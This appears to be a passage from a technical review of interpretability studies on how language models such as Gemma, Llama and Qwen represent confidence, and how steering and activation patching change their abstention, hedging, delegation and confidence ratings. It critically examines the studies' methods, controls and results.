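The steering experiment clearly changed how often Gemma abstained, but it may not have done so by changing Gemma's confidence, because the team defined confidence partly in terms of the abstain option.

In the low-margin group, the best answers had an average probability of 0.29 and the abstain option had 0.27, so Gemma was close to abstaining on many of these questions. The vector therefore separates firm answers from answers that were only slightly more likely than abstaining. The groups' average margins differ by 0.50, of which 0.15 comes from the abstain option and the rest from the best answer. That doesn't tell us how much each contributed to the steering effect, but some of the vector could simply make the abstain option more or less likely.

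The mediation analysis has a more serious version of the same problem. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when its margin was below zero. The net confidence shift is the change in that margin, so the shift and the margin before steering together determine whether Gemma abstains, regardless of what caused the shift.

Suppose an intervention's only effect is to make option 5 more likely. The example below starts from the average probabilities in Gemma's unsteered runs and doubles the weight of option 5 relative to each answer.

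| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Other three answers together | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Abstain option | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Best answer's share among the four answers | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The model now abstains. Its net confidence shift is (0.30 − 0.37) − (0.40 − 0.25), or −0.22. The paper's estimate of 0.11 per unit gives the same shift for the strongest push. The analysis would count this as a loss of confidence, although the four answers compare with one another exactly as before.

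The team also reports a correlation of −0.89 between changes in the highest answer probability and changes in the abstain probability, which they take as a sign of coherent redistribution. But the five probabilities add up to 1, so when the abstain probability rises, the four answer probabilities together must fall by the same amount.

The team recognised a similar problem in its threshold experiment. Confidence measured with option 5 available had a correlation of −0.91 with abstention, and the threshold added little. The team concluded that this measure already reflected the decision to abstain, and used confidence from the four-option test instead. The steering vector and the mediation analysis both rely on probabilities measured with option 5 available.

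### Abstaining because no option looks right

The warning that some questions may have no correct option could also lead a model to take 5 literally as "none of the above". The model might then choose 5 because it was fairly sure that the award went to someone who wasn't listed, rather than because it was unsure of the answer. In that case, steering along the vector could make the options look wrong without changing any estimate of the model's own reliability.

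Confidence still predicted abstention under the threshold prompts, which don't contain this warning, so the warning can't fully explain that correlation. But the steering experiment used only the prompt with the warning.

The effect of steering can depend heavily on the prompt. *TRAPSBench* (2026) steered Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles text, images and video, towards abstention. On control questions, the abstention rate rose only from 0% to 1% under the standard prompt, but from 11% to 54% under a prompt that gave more guidance. A result from one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of the same steering under another.

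### The team's reasons for calling it confidence

The team deliberately built the vector from the prompt with the abstain option, because steering vectors are usually taken from the context in which they will act and the team wanted the representation that the model uses when it decides. As in the confidence-rating experiments, they used only correct answers. They also balanced the answer numbers so that the vector wouldn't favour, say, option 2 over option 3. But abstaining was always option 5, so the balancing can't rule out that the vector pushes the model towards the number 5 itself.

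They also note that steering worked best at layer 31, about halfway through the network, and infer that the vector acts on something upstream of the output scores. This is evidence against the simplest alternative, that the vector feeds directly into the score for "5", because such a vector should work at least as well near the output. But a general decision to abstain could also form in the middle layers. Son and colleagues found the component common to different kinds of refusal at a similar depth or earlier.

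The best evidence comes from hidden states recorded before the model had an option to abstain. In the four-option test, Gemma's hidden state just before the answer predicted whether it would abstain later, when option 5 (abstain) became available. It still did so after the team accounted for answer-token confidence and stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.77 for what remained. At the end of the question, before the options appeared, the hidden states predicted neither kind of confidence. Information relevant to abstaining therefore forms as the model processes the options, even when it can't abstain.

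That finding avoids the circularity but is only a correlation. It also complicates the claim that confidence drives abstention, because neither measure of confidence explains the remaining signal. Difficulty, wording and the full set of answer probabilities didn't explain it either, and the team leaves open what it is. It might be a better estimate of confidence than either measure, or a judgment that none of the options fits.

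It doesn't seem to be knowledge of which answers are right. The team trained a probe for correctness on the same hidden states and removed what the two confidence measures already explained. What remained of the probe's output predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, no better than chance. But the full probe reached only 0.59 on correctness, so there was little information about correctness for Gemma to use. Stated confidence predicted correctness no better, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.60 across the four models, yet it helped to predict abstention in all of them.

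### Controls that could separate confidence from a push to abstain

The most useful control would leave out steering and add a fixed amount to the abstain option's score, chosen to produce the same overall abstention rate as steering does. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison for a vision-language model steered to abstain, and tunes the added amount by the same procedure as the steering. The DeepMind study reports neither this control nor one with random vectors for Gemma.

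If steering changed Gemma's confidence, it should have two effects that the fixed addition can't have. Steering towards low confidence should make the probabilities of the four answers more similar, so the best answer's share in the table above should fall. It should also lower the confidence Gemma states when there is no option to abstain. The best answer's share would also be a better variable for the mediation analysis, because its calculation excludes option 5.

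Another easy test would be to change the number of the abstain option. If the vector promotes abstention rather than the token "5", it should still work when abstaining is option 1. Researchers could also give Gemma questions where 5 is an ordinary answer and check whether the vector makes it choose 5 more often.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) defines the vector without using the abstain probability. It uses pairs of questions that differ in one detail, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that doesn't exist. The average difference over 64 pairs gave a direction that raised or lowered abstention in Qwen3-4B, while random vectors had no effect. Vectors from unrelated sets of questions had smaller effects than those from the matched pairs.

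Matched pairs don't fully solve the problem, because a model may already be about to decline the question about the invented novel, as happened with many of the questions Sadeghi and Becker used to find their direction. Itai and colleagues found that a direction for one cause of abstention (missing knowledge, an ambiguous question or a harmful request) affected abstention for the others, which is consistent with the causes sharing one decision to decline. Taking the vector from runs with no abstain option is cleaner. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* did this in Gemma 4, and the vector still changed abstention.

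Without such controls, the DeepMind results are stronger evidence about behaviour than about mechanism. Answer-token confidence predicts abstention in four models, and a small push along a direction related to the margin is enough to change abstention in one of them. These results fit an account in which the model compares its confidence with a threshold, but they also fit the simpler account that could explain the PopQA results, in which abstaining is just another answer that the model chooses when the others are weak.

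### Delegating a question in Llama

An internal signal would look more like a general estimate of confidence if it affected several behaviours, such as delegation. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) introduced a Delegate Game, in which a model can answer each hard question itself or pass it to someone else. The game tests whether a model uses its uncertainty without asking it to describe that uncertainty.

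*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* identifies directions in the model's hidden states that vary with uncertainty in its scores for the answer options. These directions carried over to other sets of questions, to stated confidence and to delegation. Steering along them changed how often the model delegated.

This design avoids part of the circularity in the Gemma experiment, because the directions come from uncertainty about the answers, not from a margin over abstaining. The transfer is also hard to explain if each behaviour relies only on its own prompt or habit of phrasing. However, the study reports that the directions took on an abstention-related meaning at the model's output. Steering might therefore have promoted delegation partly by making words for declining more likely, much as the directions in Kazei's experiment favoured "As".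 Adding a fixed amount to the delegate option's score would be a good control here too.

Deleting the directions had weaker and more selective effects. The researchers conclude that the directions are sufficient to influence delegation but "not uniquely necessary". This could be because the model has backup copies of the signal, or because it often delegates for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

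Training can apparently strengthen the connection between stated confidence and delegation. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* trained Llama 3.1 8B on labels that showed only whether to answer or delegate. The model's stated confidence then matched its uncertainty about the answer more closely, even though the training included no confidence ratings. Interventions on the relevant directions changed the ratings but left accuracy largely intact, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the change.

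Delegation can also change for reasons unrelated to confidence. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted confident, doubtful or neutral sentences into models' written reasoning and measured how often the models handed the task to a tool. The neutral sentence changed that rate by at least three percentage points in four of 18 experiments. In Qwen3-32B, on one set of questions, it lowered delegation by 31.4 points, more than the confident sentence did. Comparing the confident sentence only with unaltered reasoning could therefore mistake the effect of inserting a sentence for an effect of confidence.

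## Steering a direction that controls hedging

Hedging could convey finer differences in certainty than abstention does, if it followed an internal uncertainty signal. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, compared hedging with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. They found a direction that controls how much doubt a model expresses, and used it to make the wording follow the entropy more closely.

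### Scoring the doubt in an answer

Ji and colleagues define the doubt in an answer as one minus the probability that a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the answer. For example, a listener would be more confident that Bournemouth is England's 29th largest city if a model answered "Bournemouth" than if it answered "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth".

In practice, an evaluator model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads the question and answer and rates how decisive the wording is. Its instructions include four sample answers to a question about when a television character becomes a profiler:

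| Answer | Decisiveness | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| "I think" it was season 6, episode 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Not really sure, but it may be episode 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Either the first or the second episode | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Doesn't know which episode the question means | 0.0 | 1.0 |

On this scale, abstention is the most extreme form of hedging. A question's doubt score is the average over several answers sampled from the models, which were prompted to hedge when unsure.

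Four of the researchers checked the evaluator by rating 50 answers to trivia questions by hand. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the evaluator's, slightly higher than their agreement with one another (0.73). This is reassuring, but the sample was small, and the answers came from the evaluator model, not from the smaller models in the main steering test. Steering can produce odd text, and the check doesn't show that the evaluator scores such text well.

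### Finding the direction and pushing along it

The researchers selected the questions with the highest and lowest doubt scores. At each layer, they averaged each group's hidden states at the question's last token, subtracted the low-doubt mean from the high-doubt mean, and scaled the result to length 1. The resulting direction therefore reflects how the model has processed the question, not the hedges in its answer.

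They then added or subtracted a multiple of the direction at every token, in roughly the upper half of the layers at once. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, adding it raised the average doubt score and subtracting it lowered the score on three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA). Larger multiples changed the score more.

Qwen responded much less than the other two. Ji and colleagues attribute this to its longer hidden-state vectors, since adding a vector of fixed length changes a longer one proportionally less. In an earlier version of the paper, though, they also list the difference in sensitivity between models as a question for future work.

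The direction carried over well between question sets. The directions computed from the three sets were very similar from the middle layers onwards, and steering with the TriviaQA direction also changed how much doubt was expressed in answers to NQ-Open and PopQA questions.

The same evaluator chose the two groups of questions and scored the steered answers, so the test could appear to succeed even if the evaluator scored some other property of the text as doubt. The researchers therefore built a second direction using an unrelated model that measures how similar an answer is to stock phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but...". Steering Llama along that direction also changed the doubt scores on TriviaQA. Directions built using two other evaluators, from the Mixtral and Qwen families, were similar. The result probably doesn't depend on a quirk of one evaluator, although Llama 3.1 70B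 still scored the steered answers.

It is less clear that the direction is specific to hedging. For the main repair experiment, the researchers built it from questions with doubt scores of at most 0.05 or at least 0.9. On the evaluator's scale, "I'm not really sure" scores only 0.4, so a model must decline in nearly every sample to average 0.9. The direction therefore seems to separate questions a model answers without hedging from questions it declines, much like the "unknown" direction that Sadeghi and Becker used.

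Weak steering towards declining may simply produce a hedge, and one of the paper's examples fits this reading. A model had correctly named the Harlem River as the third river bounding Manhattan. Steered at a strength of 0.14, it said it was uncertain but still named the river. At 1.4, it said it could not verify the name.

### How closely hedging follows semantic entropy

Before any steering, the correlation between doubt scores and semantic entropy varied widely:

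| | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, judging by the squared correlation, a straight-line relationship accounts for 35% of the variation on TriviaQA, 14% on NQ-Open and almost nothing on PopQA. These models had been asked to hedge. Sadi and colleagues found that without such a request, hedging barely distinguishes wrong answers from right ones.

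The PopQA figure probably understates the link. If a model declines in all ten samples, the samples share one meaning, so semantic entropy is zero while the doubt score is at its maximum. Ji and colleagues point out that this isn't a real mismatch, since the model is handling its ignorance appropriately.

A few questions that the model consistently declines can hide a strong relationship between entropy and doubt. Suppose the two, both on a scale from 0 to 1, match exactly on seven questions, at 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The model consistently declines three more questions, each with an entropy of 0 and a doubt of 1. The correlation is perfect over the first seven questions but only 0.28 over all ten.

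Llama 3.1 8B consistently declined 31.0% of PopQA questions, compared with 3.2% on NQ-Open and 1.4% on TriviaQA. Counting every refusal, the 8B model declined 42.8% of PopQA questions and the 70B model declined 14.0%. The 70B model's correlation on PopQA was 0.59. But refusals can't explain the modest correlation of 0.38 on NQ-Open, where consistent refusals are rare.

Noise in the entropy measure may explain some of the rest. In one example, a model correctly named Auroras Encore as the winner of the 2013 Grand National, but its samples disagreed about the jockey and the finishing time. The entropy was 1.83, out of a maximum of ln 10 (about 2.30) for ten samples. A model that named the horse without hedging would count as badly mismatched, even though it was certain which horse won.

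### Setting the push from the entropy

The repair pushes an answer towards doubt when its wording is firmer than its entropy warrants. The strength is

a = S − V, limited to between 0 and a maximum

where S is the entropy divided by its largest possible value and V is the doubt score. For the Grand National question, S is 1.83 / 2.30, or about 0.79. If the model names the horse flatly, V is zero and the push is 0.79. If it already hedges with a doubt of 0.6, the push is only 0.19. The maximum was 0.4 for Mistral, 1.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.0 for Qwen and 4.0 for Llama 3.1 70B. Since S − V can't exceed 1, the larger limits only make sense if the researchers also rescaled the gap.

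They apply the push only to answers that a classifier flags as likely errors based on their entropy and doubt. Using doubt as well as entropy raised the classifier's AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.792 to 0.797 on TriviaQA and from 0.712 to 0.757 on PopQA. Refusals count as non-errors, so some of the gain may come from the classifier identifying questions that the model declines.

The averages over the three question sets show the effect and the cost:

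| Share of questions, before → after | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident errors | 32.4% → 22.3% | 46.9% → 29.1% | 48.1% → 34.6% | 29.7% → 23.5% |
| Hedged errors | 0% → 3.4% | 0% → 6.3% | 0% → 8.5% | 0% → 3.5% |
| Refusals | 19.1% → 27.9% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 6.1% → 10.1% |
| Right answers | 48.5% → 46.4% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 64.1% → 62.9% |

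Steering reduced confident errors in Llama 3.1 8B by 10.1 percentage points, of which 3.4 became hedged errors and 6.7 became refusals. It was meant to add nuance to the model's wording, but it mostly made the model decline more often. On the Grand National question, for example, the steered model replied that it had no real-time data and couldn't name the winner. Correct answers also fell by 2.1 points. Qwen and Llama 3.1 70B were the only models in which more of the drop turned into hedges than into refusals.

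The zeros in the table are a simplification. Ji and colleagues counted every wrong answer before steering as confident, because few answers hedged without refusing. After steering, they counted a wrong answer as confident only if its doubt score was below a threshold. This change could lower the rate slightly even if steering did nothing.

On TriviaQA, steering Llama with random vectors of the same strength cut its confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, although the average doubt in its incorrect responses stayed at 0.50. The hedging direction cut confident errors to 19.0%, only 1.1 points lower, which suggests that most of the reduction on TriviaQA did not depend on the choice of direction. The hedging direction's advantage over random vectors was much larger on NQ-Open (9.0 points) and PopQA (7.2 points), so the direction clearly matters there.

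Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried probes that predict entropy and doubt from the hidden state at the question's last token. With these predictions, Llama's confident errors fell to 22.3% on TriviaQA, 28.5% on NQ-Open and 29.7% on PopQA. The researchers call this comparable to the repair with measured values, which reached 19.0%, 26.2% and 21.6%. On TriviaQA and PopQA, however, the repair with predicted values did slightly worse than pushing along random vectors with measured values. It also raised the average doubt in right answers on PopQA to 0.39, compared with 0.20 for the repair with measured values.

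### Where the link to entropy comes from

After the repair, the correlation between doubt and entropy in Llama 3.1 8B rose to 0.63 on TriviaQA, 0.69 on NQ-Open and 0.34 on PopQA. This rise was almost guaranteed, because the researchers calculated each push from the entropy. If they had calculated it from the number of letters in the question, hedging would have followed that number instead.

The experiment therefore shows that moving the hidden state along the direction is sufficient to change a model's wording. It doesn't show that the model itself uses semantic entropy to decide how far along the direction to move. With the probes, the entropy estimate does come from the model's hidden states, but the researchers' program still has to read it and apply the push. (*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) does something similar for stated confidence, steering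 the numbers to match a probe.)

The correlations measured before steering are the study's only evidence that internal uncertainty leads models to hedge without intervention, but both could have a common cause. An obscure topic might make a model's answers vary more and also trigger cautious phrasing learned from training text. A better test would be to steer along the entropy probe's direction and check whether the model hedges more. If it did, the researchers could repeat the test while holding the internal state's position along the hedging direction at its usual value. If the extra hedging disappeared, the entropy signal would be affecting the wording through the hedging direction.

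The study also doesn't test whether hedging needs this direction. The paper describes negative steering as "removing" the feature, but steering subtracts the same amount from every hidden state. If the hidden states for two questions lie at 3 and 1 along the direction, subtracting 2 moves them to 1 and −1. They are still 2 apart, so the model can still treat the questions differently. Ablation would set both to zero. Without an ablation test, the claim that "a single direction" mediates a model's expressed uncertainty goes further than the evidence, because other directions could also produce hedges.

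### Later work on directions for doubt

*U-Space* builds its directions from vocabulary rather than example questions. It estimates which changes in a middle layer would make individual words of doubt and certainty more likely later, then subtracts the certainty words' directions from the doubt words'. Adding such a direction while Qwen3.5 processed a simple question made its answer hesitant. However, the evidence consists of individual examples, and a direction designed to promote words of doubt could be expected to produce hesitant answers.

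*Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) studies ambiguity as a source of uncertainty. The researchers steered models along the mean differences between representations of ambiguous sentences and clearer rewrites. This shifted the models' judgments of whether a sentence was ambiguous, but only weakly. The shift was larger for ambiguous sentences than for their rewrites. A fixed bonus for the answer "Yes" wouldn't produce this difference, but the researchers chose the layer where it was greatest. In one example, the steered model generated the objection that "current Dalai Lama" was slightly ambiguous because several people had held the title. Steering improved calibration only sporadically, so making a model more likely to judge sentences ambiguous doesn't reliably make its confidence more accurate.

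Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) provide the strongest evidence that hedging depends on particular features, in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*. They gave Qwen3-4B short logic puzzles, such as one about a pencil in a red, white or blue box. The pencil must be in the blue box if the puzzle rules out red and white, but it could be in the red or blue box if the puzzle rules out only white. The model wrongly gave a firm answer to 14% of the uncertain puzzles.

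They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate a model's feed-forward steps with a sparse set of features. They picked 20 features that were more active on the uncertain puzzles and pushed the output towards "might" or "could". Setting all 20 to zero cut the share of correctly hedged answers from 99% to 0%, and halving them cut it to 39%. Suppressing random features had no effect. Multiplying the 20 features by 2.5 corrected 32 of 34 wrongly firm answers.

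Part of this effect is expected, because the researchers chose features that promote those two English words. But the features seem to do more than that. They also raised accuracy on uncertain puzzles in Italian from 43.9% to 57.2%, and when the model could reply "I don't know", they turned 30 of 82 wrongly firm answers into abstentions.

In this experiment, unlike in the entropy study, the model itself turns a reason for doubt into a hedge, because the certain and uncertain puzzles differ by one premise and no outside program sets the features. But the reason for doubt is a gap in the puzzle's text, so we can't tell from this result whether the same features respond when the model is likely to be wrong about a fact.

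The features hardly affected numerical confidence. Tripling them lowered the rating below the maximum of 5 in only one of 241 overconfident cases. The model gave the number 5 an average probability of 0.95 in those cases, so tripling the features may not have been enough to change the rating. The result doesn't rule out a signal that affects both verbal hedging and numerical ratings.

In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) asked three models with 32 billion parameters to rate their confidence from 0 to 9 whenever they proposed an answer in their written reasoning. They computed a direction from the difference between mean activations for high and low ratings. Steering along this direction made the wording of the reasoning more or less confident, even though the direction came from numerical ratings.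 It also changed how likely the models were to follow a proposed answer with a word such as "Wait" and reconsider.

In ordinary runs, however, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with whether the model settled on its answer. The highest correlation possible with this data was about 0.59.

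## Tracing where a confidence rating is computed

The features that controlled hedging in Qwen3-4B barely changed its numerical confidence ratings, so the ratings may have a separate source. A model could compute its confidence when asked for a rating, by going back over the question and answer, or compute it while producing the answer and retrieve it later. Kumaran and colleagues call these just-in-time computation and cached retrieval. They tested both, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, and concluded that retrieval is the dominant mechanism, though probably not the only one.

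If they are right, a model assesses its answers even when nobody wants a rating, and the assessment could affect other behaviour too.

### The prompt as a line of tokens

The researchers showed Gemma a trivia question with the short answer it had given in an earlier run, then asked it to choose one of the ten confidence classes. For a question about the name for a hare's nest, the prompt runs roughly like this:

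```
question → answer colon → "form" → newline → next token
   → instructions and ten classes → confidence colon → rating
```

A token can receive information only from earlier tokens. The newline comes after the answer but before any mention of confidence, so its hidden state cannot depend on the request for a rating. The just-in-time account allows this state to carry facts about the answer but not an estimate of confidence. If the state does contain an estimate, and changing that estimate changes the rating, then Gemma assessed the answer before the request.

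Reusing an answer from an earlier run matters little if the text before it stays the same, because a model computes the same hidden states whether it is writing a text or reading it. Here the preceding text differed. The earlier run began with the confidence instructions, while the rating prompt begins by announcing an answer that the model gave before. That announcement may itself lead Gemma to assess the answer. The experiments can therefore show that Gemma assesses an answer before a request for a rating, but not that it does so in every conversation.

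### Changing one hidden state at a time

Most of the experiments altered the hidden state at one token and one of Gemma's 62 layers, then measured the change in the rating.

| Position | Steering | Restoring the state after corrupting the answer | Replacing the state with an average | Swapping in a state from another question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer colon | no effect | no effect | no effect | – |
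| Newline | strongest at layers 21–25 | partial recovery, peak at layer 25 | partial disruption, peak at layer 25 | moves towards the donor's rating, peak at layer 26 |
| Next token | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Confidence colon | strongest at layers 30–35 | nearly full recovery in late layers | partial disruption after layer 30 | moves towards the donor's rating, in later layers |

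The researchers computed a separate steering vector at each position and tested it on 200 questions, half with high confidence ratings and half with low ones. None of the answers contained a hedge, so the vectors could not have picked up doubt in the wording. Steering also worked at the answer's last token, but the researchers set that position aside because its hidden state encodes the answer as well as any assessment of it.

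The restoration test used 200 answers with high ratings. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages lowered the ratings to the lowest class. Restoring the newline's state at layer 25 brought back 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's state brought back none. Kumaran and colleagues expected a partial recovery because the corruption still affected every other token. The result is also consistent with other routes from the answer to the rating.

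The nearly full recovery at the confidence colon provides little evidence about how Gemma arrives at its rating. The last layer's state at the colon directly determines the rating, so restoring the colon's state at a late enough layer must recover the rating on either account.

The swaps addressed a different concern, that the newline carries the content of the answer rather than an assessment of it. Giving a high-confidence answer the state from a low-confidence one lowered its rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Both changes were larger than those from swaps between answers of the same confidence level. The researchers matched the questions and answers for length, but not for difficulty or correctness, so the swapped state might have carried a sign that the question was obscure, which Gemma turned into a rating only later. The steering result partly addresses this, since those vectors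 came only from correct answers, but correct answers can also differ in how obscure they are.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), which studies answers in written reasoning, notes that swapping the full state just before an output is likely to succeed, because that state has to carry whatever the later layers need to produce the output. This weakens the evidence from the swap at the confidence colon. It matters much less for the newline, which comes more than a hundred tokens before the rating.

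### Cutting the links between tokens

To trace how the information moves between tokens, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between chosen pairs of them. They used the full prompt and a much shorter one, in which they asked for a single digit from 0 to 9. The short prompt had few tokens between the newline and the confidence colon. With this prompt, they blocked attention in 12 consecutive layers at a time on 500 questions.

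| Prompt | Tokens that lose access | What they can no longer read | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | confidence colon | next token (control) | about 10% |
| Short | confidence colon | question and answer | about 10% |
| Short | confidence colon | newline | about 21%, peak at layers 30–36 |
| Short | newline | answer | about 20%, peak at layers 22–28 |
| Full | all later tokens | newline | 20% |
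| Full | all later tokens | last token of the answer | 50% |
| Full | all later tokens except the newline | last token of the answer | 20% |
| Full | all later tokens | whole answer | 70% |
| Full | all later tokens except the newline | whole answer | 40% |

The short prompt gives the clearest evidence for retrieval. The rating doesn't depend on the confidence colon attending to the question or the answer, but it does depend on the colon attending to the newline and, several layers earlier, on the newline attending to the answer. Information would move in this order if Gemma stored an assessment at the newline and retrieved it at the colon. However, about 79% of the ratings stayed the same when the colon couldn't attend to the newline, so this link is far from the whole mechanism.

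With the full prompt, blocking the link from the newline to the confidence colon had no effect. The researchers suggest that the information passes indirectly, through the many tokens in between. Blocking every later token's access to the newline caused a 20% change, which supports this explanation.

They also say that the blocking experiments rule out just-in-time computation, which goes too far. The experiments rule it out at the confidence colon, but the instruction tokens also come after the request and can attend to the answer. When the newline is the only later token with access to the answer, 40% of the ratings still change, well above the 10% in the control. Some instruction tokens therefore seem to take information directly from the answer, and they could be using it to compute part of the rating on request. A better test would block only the instruction tokens and the confidence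 colon from attending to the question and the answer, and leave every earlier link intact.

### More than the probability of the answer

To test whether anything Gemma stores at the newline is just the probability it gave to the answer's tokens, the researchers summarised those probabilities in six ways: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance of their logarithms, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these explained 10.0% of the variation in ratings, and the newline's state at layer 40 explained a further 38%.

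The second figure depends on the details of the regression. In another analysis with a different setting, the newline's state explained about 75% of the variation and the answer colon's about 20%. Layer 40 also comes well after the layers where changing the newline had the most effect, so 38% does not measure how much the confidence colon retrieves. The contrast with 10% is large enough to hold despite these problems. For comparison, Gemma's ratings of the same answer in two separate runs had a correlation of 0.63, so one rating explained about 40% of the variation in the other.

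Kumaran and colleagues interpret the variation in the ratings that the answer's probability does not explain as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the mean log-probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Some of the additional variation may therefore be bias, such as a tendency to give high ratings to answers on certain topics.

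Seeing a finished answer seems to make a model's confidence rating slightly more accurate. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, ratings given after answering predicted correctness better than those given beforehand in nearly all settings. The gains were mostly modest, and largest in mathematics.

### Decodable confidence that changes nothing

The hidden state at the token after the newline contains information that has no detectable effect on behaviour. Probes recovered both the answer's correctness and the rating the model was about to give, but none of the four interventions there changed the rating. Probes could also decode confidence at another colon, inside the instructions, but steering there had no effect either.

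This can easily happen in a language model, because attention can copy information from the newline to many later tokens, whether or not the model later uses the copies.

If confidence information does pass through the instruction tokens in the full prompt, some of the copies there must affect the rating, but each may contribute so little that changing one makes no visible difference. The experiments therefore show only that the next token has no noticeable influence on its own. Testing whether the copies matter together would require changing the whole run of instruction tokens at once.

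### Other prompts, questions and models

The newline played the same role when Gemma gave a number from 0 to 100, and also on mathematics problems and a multiple-choice exam. On the exam, nearly all of Gemma's ratings were high, and the swaps worked mainly for raising low ratings.

In Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, effects also appeared at the newline before they appeared at the confidence colon. Steering was weaker than in Gemma. Qwen's ratings also covered a narrower range, so the researchers had to contrast answers it rated "Likely" with answers it rated "Unlikely", rather than answers at the two ends of the scale.

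Magistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Here the researchers corrupted the question and the whole response, including the reasoning. Restoring the original state of the newline after the response recovered much of the confidence, and swapping the newline's state shifted the ratings. But replacing that state with an average had no more effect than doing the same at the next token.

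Kumaran and colleagues explain this by redundancy. Probes could decode the coming rating from the written reasoning, increasingly well towards its end, and they did about as well on its last token as on the newline. The confidence colon could therefore get the information from the reasoning when the newline's copy was missing. This is plausible, but it treats decodability as evidence that the model uses the information, and they had just shown in Gemma that this inference can fail. Averaging out the newline and the end of the reasoning together would settle the matter. If the ratings survived, the confidence information would have to reach the colon by some other route.

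### Using the same state to catch errors

The team also ran a combined test of this kind on how a model judges its own answers. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its own trivia answers and asked whether each was correct, allowing only "Y" or "N" as a reply. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it detected about a third of its errors.

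They measured this ability with d′, which is zero when a model accepts right and wrong answers equally often and rises as the two rates move apart:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. In the causal tests, which used 1,000 questions, d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09 when the researchers corrupted the answer.

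| Intervention | Layer | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt the answer, then restore its last token | 15 | 1.23 |
| Corrupt the answer, then restore the newline | 30 | 0.89 |
| Corrupt the answer, then restore the next token | any | about 0.09 |
| Average out the newline only | any | about 1.2 |
| Average out the answer's last token only | 27 | 0.82 |
| Average out both | 27 | 0.31 |

Restoring the newline recovered about 74% of Gemma's ability to detect errors, although averaging out the newline alone did not reduce it. The last two rows suggest that the newline and the last answer token hold overlapping information, because averaging out the newline made a clear difference once the last answer token's copy was also missing. The next token again contained decodable information about the verdict but had no effect, and the same was true of a token nine places after the newline.

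In another test, the researchers had GPT-4o write wrong answers to the same questions. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of the unrelated ones. Its average stated confidence was 0.31, 0.12 and 0.06 respectively. Its assessment therefore depends on the answer, not just the question's difficulty. But Gemma could answer most of these questions correctly, so it could often reject a wrong answer by comparing it with its own. It may have no better answer to use for comparison when the mistake is its own.

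The paper slightly overstates its case when it argues that confidence based only on answer probabilities could never reveal an error, because the model always picks its most probable answer. The most probable answer may have a probability of only 0.2, and a model could reject every answer that weak. The paper's data are better evidence that answer probability alone doesn't explain which errors the model detects. Among Gemma's wrong answers, answer probability hardly predicted which ones it would reject, with AUROCs of 0.48 and 0.53 in two analyses. Stated confidence predicted this better, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.70, and a probe on the newline reached 0.96.

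The newline's state also predicted which wrong answers Gemma would correct, though only with an AUROC of 0.61. None of the other measures did meaningfully better than chance.

Whether ratings and verdicts depend on the same signal is less certain. The probe's score for the verdict had a correlation of 0.60 with stated confidence, and restoring a whole hidden state restores everything in it, so ratings and verdicts could depend on different parts of that state. A more specific test would be to steer Gemma along the direction that changes ratings and check whether it accepts fewer of its wrong answers.

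### The position before the answer

Changing the state at the answer colon had no effect on ratings. Yet the same team changed Gemma's abstention rate by steering at the colon before the answer in a multiple-choice task. The two tasks use that position differently:

| | Rating task | Abstention task |
|---|---|---|
| Before the colon | the question | the question, four answers and an abstain option |
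| After the colon | an answer already in the prompt | the model's choice |
| Behaviour measured | a rating, after the answer and the instructions | that same choice |

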